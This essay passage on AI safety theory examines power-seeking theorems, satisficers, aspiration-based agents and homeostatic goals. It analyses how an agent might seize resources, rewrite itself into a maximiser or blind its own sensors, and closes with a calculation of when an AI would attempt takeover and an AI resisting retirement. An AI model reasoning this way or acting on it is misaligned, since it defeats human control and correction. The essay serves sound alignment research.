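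### What the theorems leave open

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has eight states and the agent can stay in any of them. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in eight out of ten reward assignments, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there, and we could keep them harmlessly busy counting sheep. If that conclusion is absurd because the eight states are really all alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

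He also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these values the other way round. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

This objection is especially strong for a persistence goal, because we know which states are satisfied. If the reward is 1 in "right" and 0 everywhere else, the best policy goes to "right" and stays there, however few options that leaves. If the satisfied state is being switched off, the best policy is to switch off. The theorems are useful if we don't know the goal, or worry that training will produce a different one. They also concern where an agent settles. Once it reaches a state it can hold with certainty, more power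 can't improve its prospects. The broom instead keeps working because it is never certain, and Soares's argument doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

Tarsney uses decision trees with finitely many possible outcomes and allows any utility over them. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

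Suppose the greenhouse's state has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the controller could remove that risk by seizing the local power station. If the attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the controller dismantled, it lowers the chance of success, so the controller leaves the power station alone. The controller has little reason to seek more when the state is safe and takes few resources to maintain. But if it becomes so capable that the attempt would fail less than once in a million tries, it maximises the same utility by seizing the power station.

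### Putting restraint into the utility

A utility over histories can also depend on what the agent does. For example, it could be 1 if the greenhouse reaches 20 °C and stays there *and* the agent only ever adjusts the heater and the vents, and 0 otherwise. Seizing the power station would then guarantee a utility of 0. Chess programs show that an agent can be very skilled within such limits, since they choose only among legal moves and never try to win by distracting the opponent. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling an agent a maximiser doesn't tell us whether it will rest once it reaches the state.

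Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why this kind of restraint might matter. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will produce a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Incompetent agents are safe in their model because they can't do much, as when an untrained robot falls over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. If their conditions hold, an indicator for "20 °C forever" is a clear example of the danger, because it contains almost no information about anything else people value.

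Defining the objective over whole histories is not enough to escape this result, because the outcomes in the model can be long sequences of observations, such as the logs of a computer system. Escaping it depends on whether the objective judges the agent's actions directly, and even then the objective has to cover indirect means. For example, a controller that is only allowed to adjust the heater might do so in a pattern that persuades someone else to seize the power station.

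### Objectives that stop at "enough"

A designer can change how much success the agent seeks instead of listing forbidden actions. In the table, U is a utility, c and e are numbers the designer chooses, and E[…] is an expected value.

| Design | What the agent does | Does it maximise an expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Maximises E[min(U, c)] | Yes |
| Satisficer | Makes E[U] at least c | No |
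| Band | Keeps E[U] between two limits | No |
| Aspiration | Makes the expected total equal e | No |
| Several set points | Minimises the expected sum of squared deviations | Yes |

Capping utility works for paperclips, because an agent with a cap of nine gains nothing from making a tenth, though it may still count the nine repeatedly to make sure they are there. For a persistence goal, a cap doesn't change the agent's choices, because U is already either 0 or 1, and a cap of 0.95 only makes success worth 0.95 instead of 1. "Enough" therefore has to mean a high enough *probability* of success.

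### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, it accepts the careful repair, which has an expected utility of 0.99. As we saw, no utility over histories can represent such a threshold.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this restraint is unlikely to last. Except where others penalise maximisers,

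E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer for U exists],

because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer can modify itself, turning into a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its threshold.

A reader of the post gave a case where a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would refuse the nine, and this raises her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

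Other readers replied that if Sally chose her whole policy in advance, she could plan to refuse the nine. She would then avoid the rewriting, but she would behave as a maximiser would. They also pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. This seems right, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for the general case. The inequality shows that if remaining a satisficer is good enough, so is becoming a maximiser. The design rules out neither this change nor seizing the power station to raise 0.99 to 0.999999.

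An alternative is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times, which sounds closer to a persistence goal. One reply in the discussion of the post is that the agent would then blind itself. A controller that is 96% confident of success could disconnect its thermometer, and its confidence would never fall because it would receive no further evidence.

### Agents that avoid the maximum

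In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes agents that maximise f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. For example, f might be 1 when the expected utility lies between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. (Maximising E[f(U)] would be ordinary utility maximisation, with f(U) as the utility.)

Suppose an agent aims for an expected utility between 4 and 6, and its three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one action, each with equal probability, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always choosing the better one gives an expected utility of (5 + 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 8.3, which is too high. Of the eight ways to plan one choice for each pair, only two meet the target. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. The other makes the opposite choice each time and also averages 5. The preferences in both plans are cyclic, so no utility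 function can make either of them its only best plan.

A satisficer's threshold rules out only low values, so it permits anything a maximiser does. The band also rules out values that are too high, and therefore rules out the maximiser, but it still permits extreme methods. A controller that must keep its chance of lasting success between 0.94 and 0.96 could seize every resource it can reach, raise the chance to nearly 1, and then let a random device wreck the greenhouse with probability 0.05.

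Such agents can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. The same circular plan gives an average of 5. But if the agent waits and only the actions worth 0 and 4 remain, its expected value can be at most 4. It therefore has a reason to commit to a plan before it learns which action is missing.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by having the agent keep a target and adjust it as events unfold. Their *aspiration-based* agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number instead of as large as possible.

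Suppose a greenhouse is at 15 °C and the aspiration is a rise of 5 °C. An electric heater always works and can add 2 °C or 4 °C. A stove lights with probability 0.8, and once lit can add 5 °C or 10 °C.

1. For each action, the agent finds the lowest and highest expected totals that could follow. These are 2 and 4 for the heater, 4 and 8 for the stove, and 0 for doing nothing.
2. It gives each action the aspiration within that range closest to 5, which is 4 for the heater, 5 for the stove and 0 for doing nothing.
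3. It picks one action with an aspiration of at most 5 and one with at least 5, and chooses between them at random so that the average is 5. The stove's aspiration is exactly 5, so the agent chooses the stove.
4. It carries the aspiration over to the new state, keeping its relative position. Since 5 lies a quarter of the way from 4 to 8, the aspiration with a lit stove is a quarter of the way from 5 to 10, or 6.25. If the stove fails to light, the aspiration falls to 0.
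5. With the stove lit, it repeats the procedure and chooses the high setting with probability ¼.

The expected rise is 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, as required. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the method always works if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is feasible at the start. The method also solves the previous problem. With actions worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent aims for 2 if left with 0 and 4, for 5.5 if left with 0 and 11, and for 7.5 if left with 4 and 11. These targets average 5.

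A cruder method would meet the same aspiration by choosing at random, once, between the policy with the highest expected total and the one with the lowest, with probabilities set so that the average matches the aspiration. Asked to restore the Earth's former climate, such an agent might randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The better algorithm can choose more moderate actions. Usually only a few policies reach the maximum, while many reach a given intermediate value, so designers can favour those that vary little or change little in the world.

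The example also shows why meeting a target on average is a poor substitute for holding it. The greenhouse reaches 20 °C with probability 0.6, stays at 15 °C with probability 0.2 and overheats to 25 °C with probability 0.2, so the average is 20 °C even though the greenhouse misses that temperature with probability 0.4. Such errors may cancel out in a task that recurs every week, but they don't when the goal is to hold one temperature.

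We could set the total to 1 for lasting success and 0 for failure, which makes the aspiration a probability of lasting success. With an aspiration of 0.95, the agent chooses the careful repair with probability 5/9 and the quick one with probability 4/9. This is not utility maximisation, because the agent accepts a mixture of two options but neither option by itself, which violates independence. It is also an odd way to want contentment, since the agent deliberately gives up some of its chance of lasting success. An aspiration of anywhere from 0.95 to 1 no longer requires that sacrifice, but it allows the maximum again, so the restraint must come from the preference for safe policies. The proof of the algorithm also works backwards from the end of a task, but a persistence goal has no end.

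### Several set points at once

Roland Pihlakas proposes to keep maximisation but give the agent many bounded goals, modelled on homeostasis. An agent of this kind might maximise

−(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … ),

where each d is a deviation from a set point and each w a weight. Because of the squares, two deviations of 2 cost 8 in total while a single deviation of 4 costs 16, so the agent attends to whichever goal is furthest off.

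Suppose burning one unit of fuel a day leaves the greenhouse with an expected temperature penalty of 2, and each further unit halves it. The set point for fuel use is two units a day, with a weight of 1, so missing it by one unit adds a penalty of 1. The total penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 for one unit, 1 + 0 = 1 for two units and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for three. The agent therefore burns two units and stops, although a third would hold the temperature better. Pihlakas expects such agents to rest when all their goals are nearly met, and to accept correction more easily because less is at stake in any one goal.

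This is still ordinary utility maximisation, so the agent can have the same problem as the broom. The expected squared deviation equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, so an agent whose temperature is right on average still gains by making the temperature more certain. Only its other goals limit how far it goes. If none of them covers the power station, it has no reason to leave the power station alone. The agent can also assign the extra work to a copy with fewer goals. Pihlakas replies that a properly built agent would be responsible for what its copies do and would require them to respect all its goals, which again depends on defining the agent's responsibility correctly.

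He acknowledges several open problems:

- A badly chosen set point can harm the other goals while the agent pursues a level it can't reach.
- Someone could manipulate the agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range.
- Some choices are all or nothing, so no balance is possible.
- Resources such as money have no natural set point. Their value may rise ever more slowly, but it never stops rising.
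- More aggressive agents might outcompete moderate ones.

There is also the practical difficulty that the language models in the BioBlue tests often lost one level when asked to hold two.

### Satisfying AI systems' cheap preferences

Whether an agent can have enough matters to AI developers as well as theorists. A 2026 proposal recommends that developers give AI systems what they want, such as a high score for a task, when they can easily do so and haven't caught the systems undermining human control. An AI that already gets nearly everything it wants has little to gain by rebelling. If it values the arrangement at 99% of the best possible outcome and is 90% sure that the developers will keep their word, it should try to take over only if its chance of success exceeds about 89%.

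The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it has limits. A satisfied AI might put in less effort, and satisfying its modest wants could leave its more ambitious wants to determine what it does. The AI might also become capable enough to be almost sure of success.

Much depends on whether the AI's preference can be satisfied in a limited time. If an AI wants a high score on each task, developers can satisfy it one task at a time. An AI that wants never to be retired has a persistence goal, so the developers' promise must also last forever. If there is even a small fixed risk each year that they break it for good, the chance that it lasts forever is zero, and an AI with this goal alone would prefer any plan with some chance of lasting success.
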